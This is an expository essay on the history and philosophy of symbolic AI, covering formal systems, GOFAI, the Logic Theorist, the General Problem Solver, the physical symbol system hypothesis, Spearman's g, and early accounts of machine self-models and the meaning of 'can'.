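# The formal reduction of intelligence, selfhood and history in symbolic AI

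## What it means to treat a mind as a formal system

In symbolic artificial intelligence, programmers write knowledge down as explicit symbols and supply rules for manipulating them. This approach dominated AI from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. A program might store "Socrates is a man" as a short list of symbols, store the rule "all men are mortal" as another list, and produce "Socrates is mortal" by matching the first against the second. Many of these programmers wanted to build useful machines, and many also thought they were finding out what a mind is.

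That second ambition covered intelligence, the self and the past. Researchers treated intelligence as a search through symbols that describe a problem to find symbols that describe its solution, a view that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated most boldly in 1976 as the physical symbol system hypothesis. They treated the self as a description that a system keeps of itself, such as a set of beliefs about its own beliefs and abilities. They treated the past as a starting state and a sequence of actions, from which a program could use rules to work out how things stood at each later moment. Some researchers extended this idea to human lives and scientific discoveries. To call any of these subjects reducible is to say that there is nothing more to it than its complete symbolic description, and not everyone who wrote such descriptions believed that.

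### Tokens, rules and truth

A formal system resembles a board game. In *Semantic engines*, an introduction to the philosophy of AI, Haugeland (1981) writes that defining such a game requires specifying the tokens, the starting position, and the moves the rules allow from any position.

A very small example will do. Its tokens are the letters o and E, and its starting position is the single string ooE. The one rule permits a player to take any string already on the page and write it again with two more o's in front. A derivation of three lines looks like this:

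1. ooE (the start)
2. ooooE (from line 1)
3. ooooooE (from line 2)

Anyone can check it without knowing what it is about, since only the shapes and order of the letters matter. The string oooE will never appear, however long the game lasts.

If a row of o's stands for the number of o's in it, and E stands for "is even", then the first line reads "two is even", which is true. The rule can lead only from truths to truths, because adding two to an even number gives another even number. Logicians call such a rule truth-preserving. Whether a rule preserves truth depends on the interpretation as well as the rule. If E instead means "is a prime number", the first line is still true, but the second reads "four is a prime number", which is false. Formal logic works the same way on a larger scale. Its best-known rule, modus ponens, allows one to write down Q whenever P and "if P then Q" are already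 written, whatever sentences P and Q are. Haugeland writes that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself", where syntax means the manipulation of shapes and semantics means what the shapes stand for. He calls a machine that works on this principle a "semantic engine", a name he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

A good interpretation is hard to find. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints rows of ordinary numerals and signs, such as 71÷92×, that look like nonsense. If the marks are in code, one key turns that row into "1 = 83 + 7", which has the form of an equation but is false. Another turns it into "9 = 27 ÷ 3", which is true, and makes the machine's other outputs true as well. The fifteen marks can be reassigned among their usual meanings in over a trillion ways, and nearly all of them yield nonsense, so a key that makes every output true plausibly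 gives the marks' meaning.

Haugeland also requires that a formal system be self-contained, that it have no borderline positions, and that a player be able to check any move in a finite number of steps. A system that meets these conditions can be made of completely different materials. In peg solitaire, pegs jump over one another on a board with thirty-three holes. Haugeland describes a second game, in which a player moves thirty-three marked dominoes between two baskets. The two are the same game because each position and legal move in one has a counterpart in the other. If thinking is a formal system, then by the same reasoning it should not matter whether neurons or transistors carry it out.

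Arithmetic is the easy case, though, because an output only has to be true, while a reply in conversation also has to make sense. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "Chicago" is false, but it makes more sense than a true remark about the sum of two and seven. Haugeland could name several further conditions, including rationality, relevance and reliable links to the senses, but he could not give a rule that would preserve good sense as the rules of logic preserve truth. He thought this was one of the deepest problems facing the new science of cognition.

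### From reckoning to a machine

The idea that thought might be a formal system is older than computers. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reasoning is reckoning, the adding and subtracting of names. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to do this reckoning with actual numbers. In drafts of 1679 he assigned prime numbers to simple concepts and their products to compound ones. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then man, the rational animal, is 6, and "every man is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6. George Boole, in *The Laws of Thought* (1854), used an algebra of classes. Let x stand for the sheep, 1 for everything and 0 for nothing, and let multiplication mean selecting. Selecting the sheep from among the sheep changes nothing, so x² = x. Using something close to school algebra, Boole rearranged this to get x(1 − x) = 0, which means that nothing is both a sheep and not a sheep,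 an instance of the principle of contradiction.

None of this explained what in a mind would do the calculating. In Haugeland's account, the rules of reason seem to apply to thoughts because of what the thoughts mean, so something in the head must understand the thoughts and apply the rules. But that inner reasoner has to think, and its thinking needs an explanation too.

Alan Turing's paper of 1936, "On Computable Numbers", supplied a way out. Turing described an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table fixes, for each state and each symbol under the head, what the device writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Four entries are enough to test the strings of the small system above:

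| State | Symbol under the head | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| A (the starting state) | o | moves right, enters B |
| B | o | moves right, enters A |
| A | E | writes "true", stops |
| B | E | writes "false", stops |

The device sorts true claims about even numbers from false ones, though no part of it understands evenness. Turing proved that a single universal machine can reproduce every step of any other Turing machine, given a coded description of that machine on its tape. A digital computer is a universal machine with limited memory. The proof covers only Turing machines. Nobody has proved the further claim that they can imitate every automatic formal system, but Haugeland, who calls it Church's thesis after the logician Alonzo Church, considers it almost certainly true.

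John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, found it hard to trace any influence of the old philosophers on the field. In his draft *Review of John Haugeland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987), he thought that what people attempted came almost entirely from their experience with computers. Boole is perhaps an exception, since modern logic descends in part from his algebra and McCarthy himself wanted machines to use logic. Hobbes and Leibniz seem to have anticipated the idea of the mind as a formal system rather than passed it on to the programmers.

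### Good old-fashioned AI

The philosophical claim behind symbolic AI is usually called "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI, a name from Haugeland's book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). Haugeland took the claim to consist of two propositions. The first is that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, even if some of the thinking is unconscious. The second is that thinking about things reasonably amounts to an inner faculty for manipulating symbols automatically. He chose "old-fashioned" deliberately because, as he told Pagondiotis in the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), the approach had dominated AI and much of psychology for about a quarter of a century, and by the mid-1980s younger scientists were leaving it for networks of simple connected units.

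Those networks and their ancestors, the perceptrons Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, fall outside the definition. Perceptrons learned by adjusting numerical weights. A symbol in Haugeland's sense has a definite meaning, such as "cat" or "mat", but a single weight need not. Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, also falls outside the definition because it deals with signals and feedback. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, therefore calls it a mistake to use "AI" for symbolic AI alone.

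Haugeland narrowed the category further by leaving out expert systems, the commercial programs that applied specialists' knowledge, because their makers claimed nothing about psychology. GOFAI is therefore narrower than symbolic AI. It is a thesis about minds, and a person can use symbolic AI as a way of writing programs without holding that thesis.

McCarthy separated the theory behind AI, that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour, from the question of whether human intelligence is itself digital. His review opens with the complaint that Haugeland gets the "very idea" wrong by treating AI as a branch of biology, when it belongs to computer science and studies how a machine can achieve goals with limited information. He left the question about human intelligence to psychologists and physiologists, and pointed out that hormones may act on thought in a continuous way. If they do, Haugeland's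 thesis would be in doubt, but McCarthy's would survive because a programmer could add a simulation of the hormones. Haugeland regarded his thesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false, while McCarthy compared it to an open conjecture in mathematics.

### A chess program, a claim about chess and a rating

Formalisation means stating something as symbols and explicit rules. The rules of chess, for example, are already formal, and a programmer can easily make a machine list the 30 or 35 legal moves in an average position, but choosing among them is hard. Haugeland calculates that looking ahead five moves by each side means considering about 10¹⁵ possibilities, and looking ahead through a typical forty-move game means considering 10¹²⁰. If the program considers only three plausible moves at each turn, looking five moves ahead involves 59,049 possibilities. It picks those three using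 heuristics, which are rules of thumb that narrow the search but don't guarantee the best move. Once the programmer has written down the rules and heuristics, chess play has a formal description, but a machine can follow its heuristics perfectly and still lose because they are poor.

Reduction is the stronger claim that a grandmaster's skill consists only of running some program like this. Evidence for it would have to come from how people play, not from the machine's victories, because a machine might win by a method that no human uses.

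Measurement on one scale is something else again. Chess federations give each player a number, the Elo rating, which they calculate from results. If two players have ratings A and B, the first can expect an average score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A player with a lead of 200 points should therefore score about 0.76. The formula contains nothing about bishops, plans or search. Federations can rate thousands of people whose thinking nobody has formalised, and a finished program has no rating until it has played. Two players with the same rating may reach it by entirely different means.

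McCarthy's review gives an example from checkers of what a single score can leave out. Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored each position by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of kings and control of the centre, and learned the weights from master games. But books on checkers also explain that one king can pin two enemy men against the edge of the board, which can decide the game once the remaining men have become kings. The disaster may be 30 moves away, too far ahead for the program to search, and the advice does not fit readily into a weighted sum. A programmer could add the trick by hand, but McCarthy wanted a program that one could tell about the trick without knowing how the program worked. Such a program needs a way to represent the situation as well as to score it.

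### The general factor

Symbolic AI mostly described intelligence as a structure made of symbols and procedures. The practice of treating it as an amount comes from mental testing. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman's "'General Intelligence,' Objectively Determined and Measured" compared schoolchildren's results in different subjects. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, and 0.63 even between classics and musical ability, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Spearman proposed that a single common factor, which he called g, influenced all the scores.

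In modern notation, a person's standardised score on test j is

z_j = a_j g + s_j,

where g is the person's standing on the common factor, a_j is the test's loading (how strongly its scores go with g), and s_j is whatever is peculiar to that test, including luck. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 will show correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and a statistician who has only the correlations can work back to the loadings.

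This calculation summarizes how people differ without describing how any of them thinks. If everybody had exactly the same memory, memory would contribute nothing to g, however much thinking depends on it. The correlations also do not show that there is a single cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to produce correlations like Spearman's from many small independent factors, with each test drawing on an overlapping sample of them. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist writing for Genetics and Human Agency, compares g to an "HQ" calculated by averaging a person's blood pressure, cholesterol, lung function and so on. Such a number might predict who will fall ill even though no organ in the body produces it.

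Defenders of g can accept most of this and still insist that the factor matters. In *Value of intelligence*, Gottfredson, a prominent and much-disputed advocate of g, turns from the strengths and weaknesses within one child to differences in a single ability across many people, which she measures by full-scale IQ. Her question is how people rank, and g suits it. Haugeland asked what it takes to think at all, and he explained in his book why he considered IQ irrelevant to that question. McCarthy disputed much else in the book but listed that passage among its good points.

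AI programs could pass parts of intelligence tests. Rapaport (1986), in *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, describes opening a university course with an "artificial IQ test" whose questions resembled those on real IQ tests. The students learned only afterwards that AI programs could handle every item. Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, for example, solved geometric puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" Rapaport suggested to the class that either the program might be intelligent or, if a mechanical procedure can solve such puzzles, solving them might not be a sign of intelligence. Each program handled only one sort of question, and ANALOGY's skill at geometric analogies did not help it understand a story. In schoolchildren, by contrast, such abilities tend to occur together, and Spearman had inferred g from this.

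## Intelligence as search through symbols, 1955 to 1976

Symbolic AI based its account of thinking largely on one program, the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed it together in late 1955. Newell and Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and Simon was a political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Their 1956 report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, likens the program's rules of thumb to what people do when they solve problems, and contrasts them with the systematic procedures that computers ordinarily followed.

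Simon tried the design on people before a computer could run it. The historian of science Lorraine Daston recounts in *Simon and the Sirens* (2015) that Simon gave index cards to his wife, his children and several graduate students, and each person acted as one component of the program while the group worked on theorems. Nobody needed to follow the whole proof, just as no part of Turing's device for testing even numbers understands evenness.

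### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. One of its axioms is "(A or A) implies A". Two operations can turn an axiom into a new expression. Substitution puts any chosen expression in place of every occurrence of a letter. Replacement swaps an expression for one that is equivalent by definition, such as "not-X or Y" for "X implies Y".

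An early theorem in chapter 2 is "(A implies not-A) implies not-A", or in plain words, a statement that implies its own falsehood is false. The proof takes three lines:

1. (A or A) implies A (the axiom)
2. (not-A or not-A) implies not-A (substituting not-A for A)
3. (A implies not-A) implies not-A (rewriting the first "or" as "implies")

Anyone can check this proof, but finding it is harder, because the axiom allows endlessly many substitutions and almost none of them help. The Logic Theorist therefore worked backwards from the theorem, comparing it with an axiom and using each mismatch to choose the next step. Here the axiom and the theorem both have "implies" as their main connective. The axiom has A on the right where the theorem has not-A, so the program tried substituting not-A for A. The axiom then had "not-A or not-A" on the left where the theorem had "A implies not-A", and the definition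 of "implies" removed that mismatch.

When the program could not make any axiom match, it switched to an easier problem. To prove Q when its list contained "P implies Q", it tried to prove P, because Q would then follow by modus ponens. To prove "A implies C" when it already had "A implies B", it tried to prove "B implies C". Each new problem could lead to several more, so the search branched like a tree.

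*The Logic Theorist and its children*, a short history of the program, reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems of chapter 2. Its proof of one theorem was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the proof in an article with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* did not publish it.

### What rules of thumb buy, and what they cost

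If a problem offers B choices at every step and the solution lies D steps away, there are B^D possible paths of that length. Cutting 30 choices to three, as in Haugeland's chess example, leaves 59,049 paths over ten steps instead of about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. But even with three choices a step, the number of paths passes that larger figure at the 31st step. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) accepted that such selectivity usually postpones the exponential explosion rather than preventing it.

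A mechanical procedure can settle every case in this part of logic, so giving up the guarantee of an answer was a real sacrifice. At the end of the 1950s, the logician Hao Wang programmed a systematic method of this sort on an IBM 704. It outperformed the Logic Theorist at the same task, proving more than 200 theorems from the opening chapters of *Principia* in under three minutes, excluding time spent reading cards and printing.

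The defeat matters less if the aim is to explain how people find proofs, since few people use Wang's method. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) listed "heuristics versus algorithms" among the disputes of 1955 to 1965 that set AI apart from the rest of computer science. He warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history. Still, his side of the argument needed evidence about people, which a count of theorems could not supply.

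### The General Problem Solver and people thinking aloud

Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver or GPS (1957), kept its method separate from its subject matter. A person supplied the objects, the operations that change them, a list of the differences that matter, and a table showing which operations reduce which differences. GPS then compared the current object with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an operation to reduce it. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

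In one of its logic problems GPS had to turn R·(~P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R. Here the dot means "and", ∨ means "or", ⊃ means "implies" and ~ means "not". The successful path, leaving out the false starts, looks like this:

| Expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R·(~P ⊃ Q) | R is on the wrong side | A·B can become B·A |
| (~P ⊃ Q)·R | ⊃ where the goal has ∨ | ~A ⊃ B can become A ∨ B |
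| (P ∨ Q)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order | A ∨ B can become B ∨ A |
| (Q ∨ P)·R | none | |

GPS often could not yet apply the operation that would reduce a difference, so it made removing the obstacle a new goal. Its creators illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the next goal is to contact the shop.

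To find out whether people work this way, Newell and Simon gave students similar strings and rules, without telling them that the puzzles were logic, and asked them to talk while they worked. They then set the typed record, called a protocol, beside the trace that GPS printed on the same problem. In a comparison they published in 1961, the program's steps matched many of one student's. But the student changed both halves of an expression at once, while GPS changed them one at a time. He later remarked that he should have changed only one half, and GPS had no way to reconsider a past step like that.

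Newell and Simon tried to predict one person's next remark, whereas Spearman had compared many children's marks. Their test is demanding because a wrong sequence shows up immediately. But it is less independent than it looks, because Newell and Simon say that many of the basic mechanisms of GPS came from studying protocols. If the program fits the people who inspired it, that is weaker evidence than if it fits new people on new problems.

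In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon moved on to new problems. One was the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and the solver is told only that D is 5. The other nine letters can be matched to the nine remaining digits in 362,880 ways, but nobody tries them one by one. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column is L + L + 1, so R is odd. In the left-hand column, 5 + G makes R, so R must be more than 5, which leaves 7 or 9. Newell and Simon charted such deductions, along with the wrong guesses and retreats, as paths through a space of partial solutions.

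The psychologist John Anderson (1993) wrote that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's conception of problem solving still framed research on the subject. He noted that Gestalt psychologists had used puzzles to embarrass the behaviourists but had not analysed how people solve them. His judgment covers only problem solving, and a theory that organises the study of puzzles may not extend to everything else a mind does.

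George Ernst and Newell tested the generality of GPS in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969) by adapting the program to eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration, parsing sentences and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. GPS could solve problems of all eleven kinds, but only fairly simple ones, and widening its range had not made it more powerful. It also depended heavily on how a person had described the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, means-ends analysis leads almost straight to the solution if the person describing the task ranks the position of the largest disc as the most important difference, but choosing that ranking is a good part of solving the puzzle.

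The result therefore supports the claim that one procedure can work in many fields once somebody has put them into the right form. It gives much less support to the idea of a machine that can take up an unfamiliar problem. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell turned increasingly to the inflexibilities that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of mind. That work eventually led to Soar, a program he and his colleagues intended as a single framework for many kinds of thought.

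### A program sits an aptitude test

Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, written at MIT and finished in 1963, applied this style of programming to questions psychologists had devised to rank people. Evans took its "A is to B as C is to what?" puzzles from the American Council on Education's aptitude tests for college entrants. Each puzzle offered five figures to choose from.

Evans entered the drawings as lists of lines and curves. ANALOGY worked out which objects each figure contained, whether one lay inside, above or to the left of another, and whether turning, reflecting or enlarging one would produce another. Then it described the change from A to B. Suppose A is a circle inside a triangle, B is the triangle alone, and C is a dot inside a square. The first description would be "the circle inside the triangle disappears", which cannot apply to C because C has no circle. The program loosened the description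 to fit each possible answer. "The inner object disappears" fits a square alone, but a dot alone needs a vaguer description, such as "one of the two objects disappears". ANALOGY chose the answer that kept the most detail in the description, which here is the square.

Evans compared his program ANALOGY with high-school students and reported that it did about as well as they did. His account explains how ANALOGY got its score, but it would explain a student's equal score only if the student compared descriptions in a similar way.

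### Simon's ant

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon described an ant making its way home across a beach. Its path winds and doubles back, and looks complicated when drawn. But the ant is only heading roughly for home and going round the pebbles and ridges it meets, so most of the path's complexity comes from the beach. Simon suggested that human beings, considered as thinking systems, may likewise rely on a few simple processes and behave in complicated ways because their surroundings are complicated.

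If Simon was right, a short program could be a serious theory of thought, and the brevity of GPS would count in its favour. The idea fits DONALD + GERALD well, since the twists in a solver's path mostly follow the structure of the sum. It fits expertise less easily. A chess master and a beginner behave very differently at the same board, so the difference must lie in the players. Simon answered by counting the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment in which the simple processes operate. This keeps the processes simple but makes the claim much weaker than it first appears, because the environment now includes most of what distinguishes one mind from another.

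By 1976 Newell and Simon estimated that a chess program would need about 50,000 stored patterns to play at master level. They thought recognising a pattern could often replace searching. Newell lists "search versus knowledge" as a dispute that ran from 1965 to 1980 and looked like a change of paradigm within AI.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon stated the general claim about physical symbol systems that lay behind twenty years of programs. A physical symbol system is a machine containing physical patterns called symbols, expressions built from those symbols, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system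 can carry out that process. For example, a robot's expression for a door designates the door if it lets the robot open the door or steer round it, and the robot interprets its plan when it carries the plan out.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Sufficiency means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Necessity means that anything generally intelligent, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon used "general intelligence" to mean intelligence with the scope of human action, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented the claim as an empirical one that could be false, and compared it with the germ theory of disease, from which doctors know what sort of cause to look for before anyone has identified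 a particular germ.

Newell and Simon based their case for sufficiency on programs that researchers had built to do tasks that seem to call for intelligence, beginning with puzzles and games and going on to language, vision and design. By their own account, few of these programs performed like expert professionals. The best-known exceptions were Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. Chess programs had reached the level of competent amateurs, and programs that had to see, hear speech or move about in real space were well short of human ability. This evidence showed that symbol systems could do many separate things, but not that one system could do all of them, as the hypothesis claimed. Newell and Simon replied in effect that no limit had yet appeared and that the field had received little money and few people. But this reply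 makes sufficiency hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on a program that was too small or badly organised.

The evidence for necessity came from psychology, chiefly the protocol studies, and from the lack of rivals. Behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had not shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and neither school had a theory as specific as a program. This criticism was fair in 1976, but the lack of a competitor is weak support for a claim about every possible intelligent system. Newell and Simon added that the rival theories were vague enough to be restated in terms of information processing. If almost any theory can be, the prediction that minds will prove to be symbol systems "upon analysis" may exclude very little. For example, an ordinary computer, which is a symbol system, can simulate a network of simple units, but it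 does not follow that the network thinks by manipulating symbols.

The lecture's second hypothesis is that symbol systems solve problems by producing candidate solutions and altering them until one passes a test. In Plato's *Meno*, a character asks how a person can look for what he does not know, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Newell and Simon answered that to state a problem is to have a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates. A chess player, for example, can recognise checkmate without knowing how to bring it about.

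Newell and Simon held that "there is no 'intelligence principle'" and that the amount of search does not measure the intelligence of the searcher. Suppose somebody cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chequerboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. One solver could spend a very long time trying every arrangement. Another could notice that the missing corners have the same colour and that every domino covers one square of each colour, so the covering is impossible. The second solver understands the problem far better despite searching far less. Newell and Simon did not know how to make a program discover that way of looking at the board, and called the choice of representations largely unexplored territory.

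### Four predictions

Simon had been less cautious at the start. In a November 1957 talk to operations researchers, which he and Newell published the next year as "Heuristic Problem Solving", he made four predictions for the following ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later used them to argue against the whole field.

In a 1957 talk, Simon said he expected a computer to become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1967 the best-known program, MIT's Mac Hack, played in human tournaments at the level of a club amateur. In 1976 Newell and Simon thought brute-force search much less promising than it had once seemed, partly because grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches. They may well have been right about grandmasters, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match without imitating them. It could examine up to 200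 million positions a second.

He also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, but none had done so by 1967. The Logic Theorist's elegant proof was a new proof of a known theorem. A much stronger case came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra open since the 1930s, though people, not the program, had posed it.

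Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had already used the ILLIAC computer to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, in 1957. It attracted more interest as an experiment than admiration as music, and critics reached no consensus of the kind Simon had predicted in those ten years.

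Simon came closest with his prediction that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. Most never did, but by 1976 Newell and Simon considered information processing the leading approach in cognitive psychology, and Anderson's later verdict on problem solving supports them, at least in that area. None of Simon's four predictions had clearly come true by its deadline. This is strong evidence that he misjudged how hard the problems were, but much weaker evidence against the hypothesis of 1976, which set no dates.

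### Offices, air defence and the theory of mind

Simon's picture of thought began in the study of organisations. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he examined how officials make decisions when they cannot know every option or foresee every result. Economists at the time commonly assumed that people rank all the possibilities and pick the best. Simon argued that real people lack the information and computing power for this, so they look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. He called the general idea bounded rationality. The Logic Theorist also satisficed, since it stopped at the first proof it found instead of looking for the shortest. Daston quotes Simon's 1991 remark that his whole scientific output could be called largely a gloss on *Administrative Behavior*. She also traces the Logic Theorist's division into subroutines to the division of labour in factories,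 where managers split skilled work into parts that need less skill.

Newell came to the subject through military research. *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) describes his work at RAND on logistics, organisations and a mock air-defence station in which crews responded to simulated raids. He and Shaw made a calculating machine print imitation radar maps for the crews, which helped persuade Simon that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers. *Inventing Intelligence*, Jonnie Penn's doctoral thesis, relates this work to the priorities of the American military and industry between 1952 and 1961, and connects Simon's part in it with management science and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run large operations efficiently. Some of the money also came from the military. Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review* (1966) names the Defense Department's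 Advanced Research Projects Agency as its main sponsor and also lists support from the Mellon family. Newell and Simon acknowledged the same agency in 1976, along with the National Institutes of Mental Health.

None of this makes the theory false. Darwin took a central idea from Malthus's writing on population and poverty, and biologists do not judge natural selection by what they think of Malthus. A theory of thought that began in offices and air-defence exercises has to be tested like any other, and the relevant evidence is the protocols, the chess programs and the failures of GPS. Penn also argues that comparing minds to computers helped make it seem normal to organise social life mathematically. That argument concerns the idea's effects and could be correct whether or not minds are symbol systems.

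The origins help to explain which evidence the researchers collected. An official is usually given a goal and has to find an efficient way of reaching it. A student with a logic puzzle is in much the same position, and so was GPS. Daston objects that bounded rationality not only admits the mind's limits but adds its own by leaving out deliberation and insight. Drawing on the historian Stephanie Dick's work on early theorem-proving programs, she adds that mathematicians had begun to turn proofs into finite sequences of rule-bound steps well before anyone tried to mechanise them. The Logic Theorist therefore started from material that people had spent decades putting into a form that suited such a program. Its 38 proofs are good evidence about search in a field that already has symbols, rules and a test for success. They are much weaker evidence of how a mind gets that far with a problem nobody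 has prepared, and Newell and Simon themselves placed the question of how a system constructs its own problem space "on the frontier" of research.

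## The self as a model, a set of beliefs and a symbol, 1959 to 2015

One of the students whom Newell and Simon compared with GPS remarked, looking back, that he should have changed only half of an expression. To make that remark, he needed some description of himself, including what he had done and could have done instead. GPS worked with descriptions of logical expressions and goals, but it had no description of itself. Several researchers outside the Carnegie group tried to work out what such a description would need to contain.

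John McCarthy's "Programs with Common Sense" (1959) represented the self with a symbol, I. It proposed a program, the Advice Taker, that would decide what to do by deducing it from a list of sentences. In the paper's main example, the program has to get to the airport. Its premises include at(I, desk), want(at(I, airport)) and some facts about cars and walking, and it concludes that it should walk to the car. The deduction would work just as well if "John" replaced I throughout, provided that John is the one who then walks to the car.

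### Minsky's models of models

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Marvin Minsky of MIT tried to explain why questions about mind and body confuse people. He began by defining a model. For an observer B, an object A* is a model of A to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A that interest B. A street map, for example, is a better model of a town for a driver than for a plumber. Minsky thought that any definition that left out the observer would be circular.

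Minsky called the world W and a person in it M. When M answers questions about the world, an observer can suppose that M contains a model of it, W*. The person is part of the world, so there is also a model of M, called M*. A second star marks a model of a model.

| Model | What it models | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| W* | the world | Will this box fit through the door? |
| M* | the person | How tall am I? |
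| W** | W* | What sort of place is the world? |
| M** | M* | What kind of thing am I? |

A man can say how tall he is from M*, which represents his height much as W* represents the height of a door. To say what kind of thing he is, he needs M**, a description of how M* is organised, because the answer is a general statement about M* rather than a single entry in it.

Minsky used this scheme to explain why people believe that mind and body are separate. A person's model of the world has roughly two parts, one dealing with weight, shape and position, and the other with goals, meanings and social life. M* is divided the same way, with one part covering the person's body and the other his social and psychological life. M** reflects this division, so when asked what he is, he answers that he has a body and a mind. The boundary between the parts is blurred, so he has difficulty as soon as he tries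 to say more.

Minsky didn't expect science to remove the division. Quantum theory underlies chemistry, but chemists still think in chemical concepts because quantum theory is too remote from most practical problems. In the same way, a person who accepted a complete physical theory of the brain would find it convenient to explain a friend's lateness by her motives and a broken cup by gravity.

Minsky's explanation of free will is more speculative. Children learn to recognise and dislike compulsion. Later they hear that laws govern their behaviour, and they wrongly class this as compulsion too. When such a person asks how his own mind works, he finds that he knows the rules in some areas but not in others. He could attribute the rest to chance, but being at the mercy of chance is just as unpleasant. So he adds a third part to his model of himself and calls it the will. Minsky observed that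 this part has to stay empty, because whenever the person notices a regularity in it, he moves that regularity to the part governed by rules.

If Minsky was right, people would believe in dualism and free will whether or not these beliefs were true. Their feeling obvious is therefore weaker evidence that they are true, though this doesn't show that they are false. Minsky called his story about childhood a conjecture and gave no experimental evidence for it. He inferred that intelligent machines would probably be as confused and stubborn about mind and matter as people are, and that the strength of their convictions would be evidence only about their models of themselves.

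Minsky also said his notion of a model was too crude to support a technical theory. W** contains W* in the sense that it must be able to run W* as a subroutine, but W* can also contain W** in a more ordinary sense. Parts of a machine don't normally contain each other, so "contains" cannot have its usual meaning here. He thought progress would require much better ideas about how symbols can represent processes.

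A machine can have a complete description of itself without paradox. A Turing machine can print its own full description and still perform any other computation, and a program can use such a description to calculate what it would do in an imagined situation. Later theories of agents that rewrite themselves built on this possibility. But no machine can analyse every step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first.

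### What a deterministic program can do

The student's remark also contained the idea that he could have done otherwise. A program that plans needs this idea too, because it has to compare the results of the different actions it can take. But a program is deterministic, so in one sense it can take only one action. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a definition of "can" that would let a program recognise its alternatives without denying that it is deterministic.

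They pictured the world as a set of simple machines, or automata, that send one another signals. To find out what one automaton can do, they imagined cutting the lines that carry its signals to the others and sending arbitrary signals in their place. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would produce it, even if the automaton will never send that sequence.

In their example, three automata all start in state 0. At every step, the second adds to its own state the signal from the first and twice the signal from the third. The first sends a 2 and then only 1s, while the third sends only 0s. The second therefore goes through states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, skipping state 1. If the line from the first automaton were cut and a 1 sent in place of the opening 2, the second would go straight to state 1. So the first *can* put it there, although it never will. Replacing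 the third automaton's signals in the same way would not put the second in state 1, because the second would still receive the opening 2 from the first and jump to state 2 or higher.

Whether a person can do something depends on where one makes the cut. With the cut at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. With the cut where nerve impulses reach the muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a third cut, between an "organ of will" and the part of the brain that holds knowledge. With that cut, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. They thought people use all these senses of "can" and that it was a mistake to look for a single best one.

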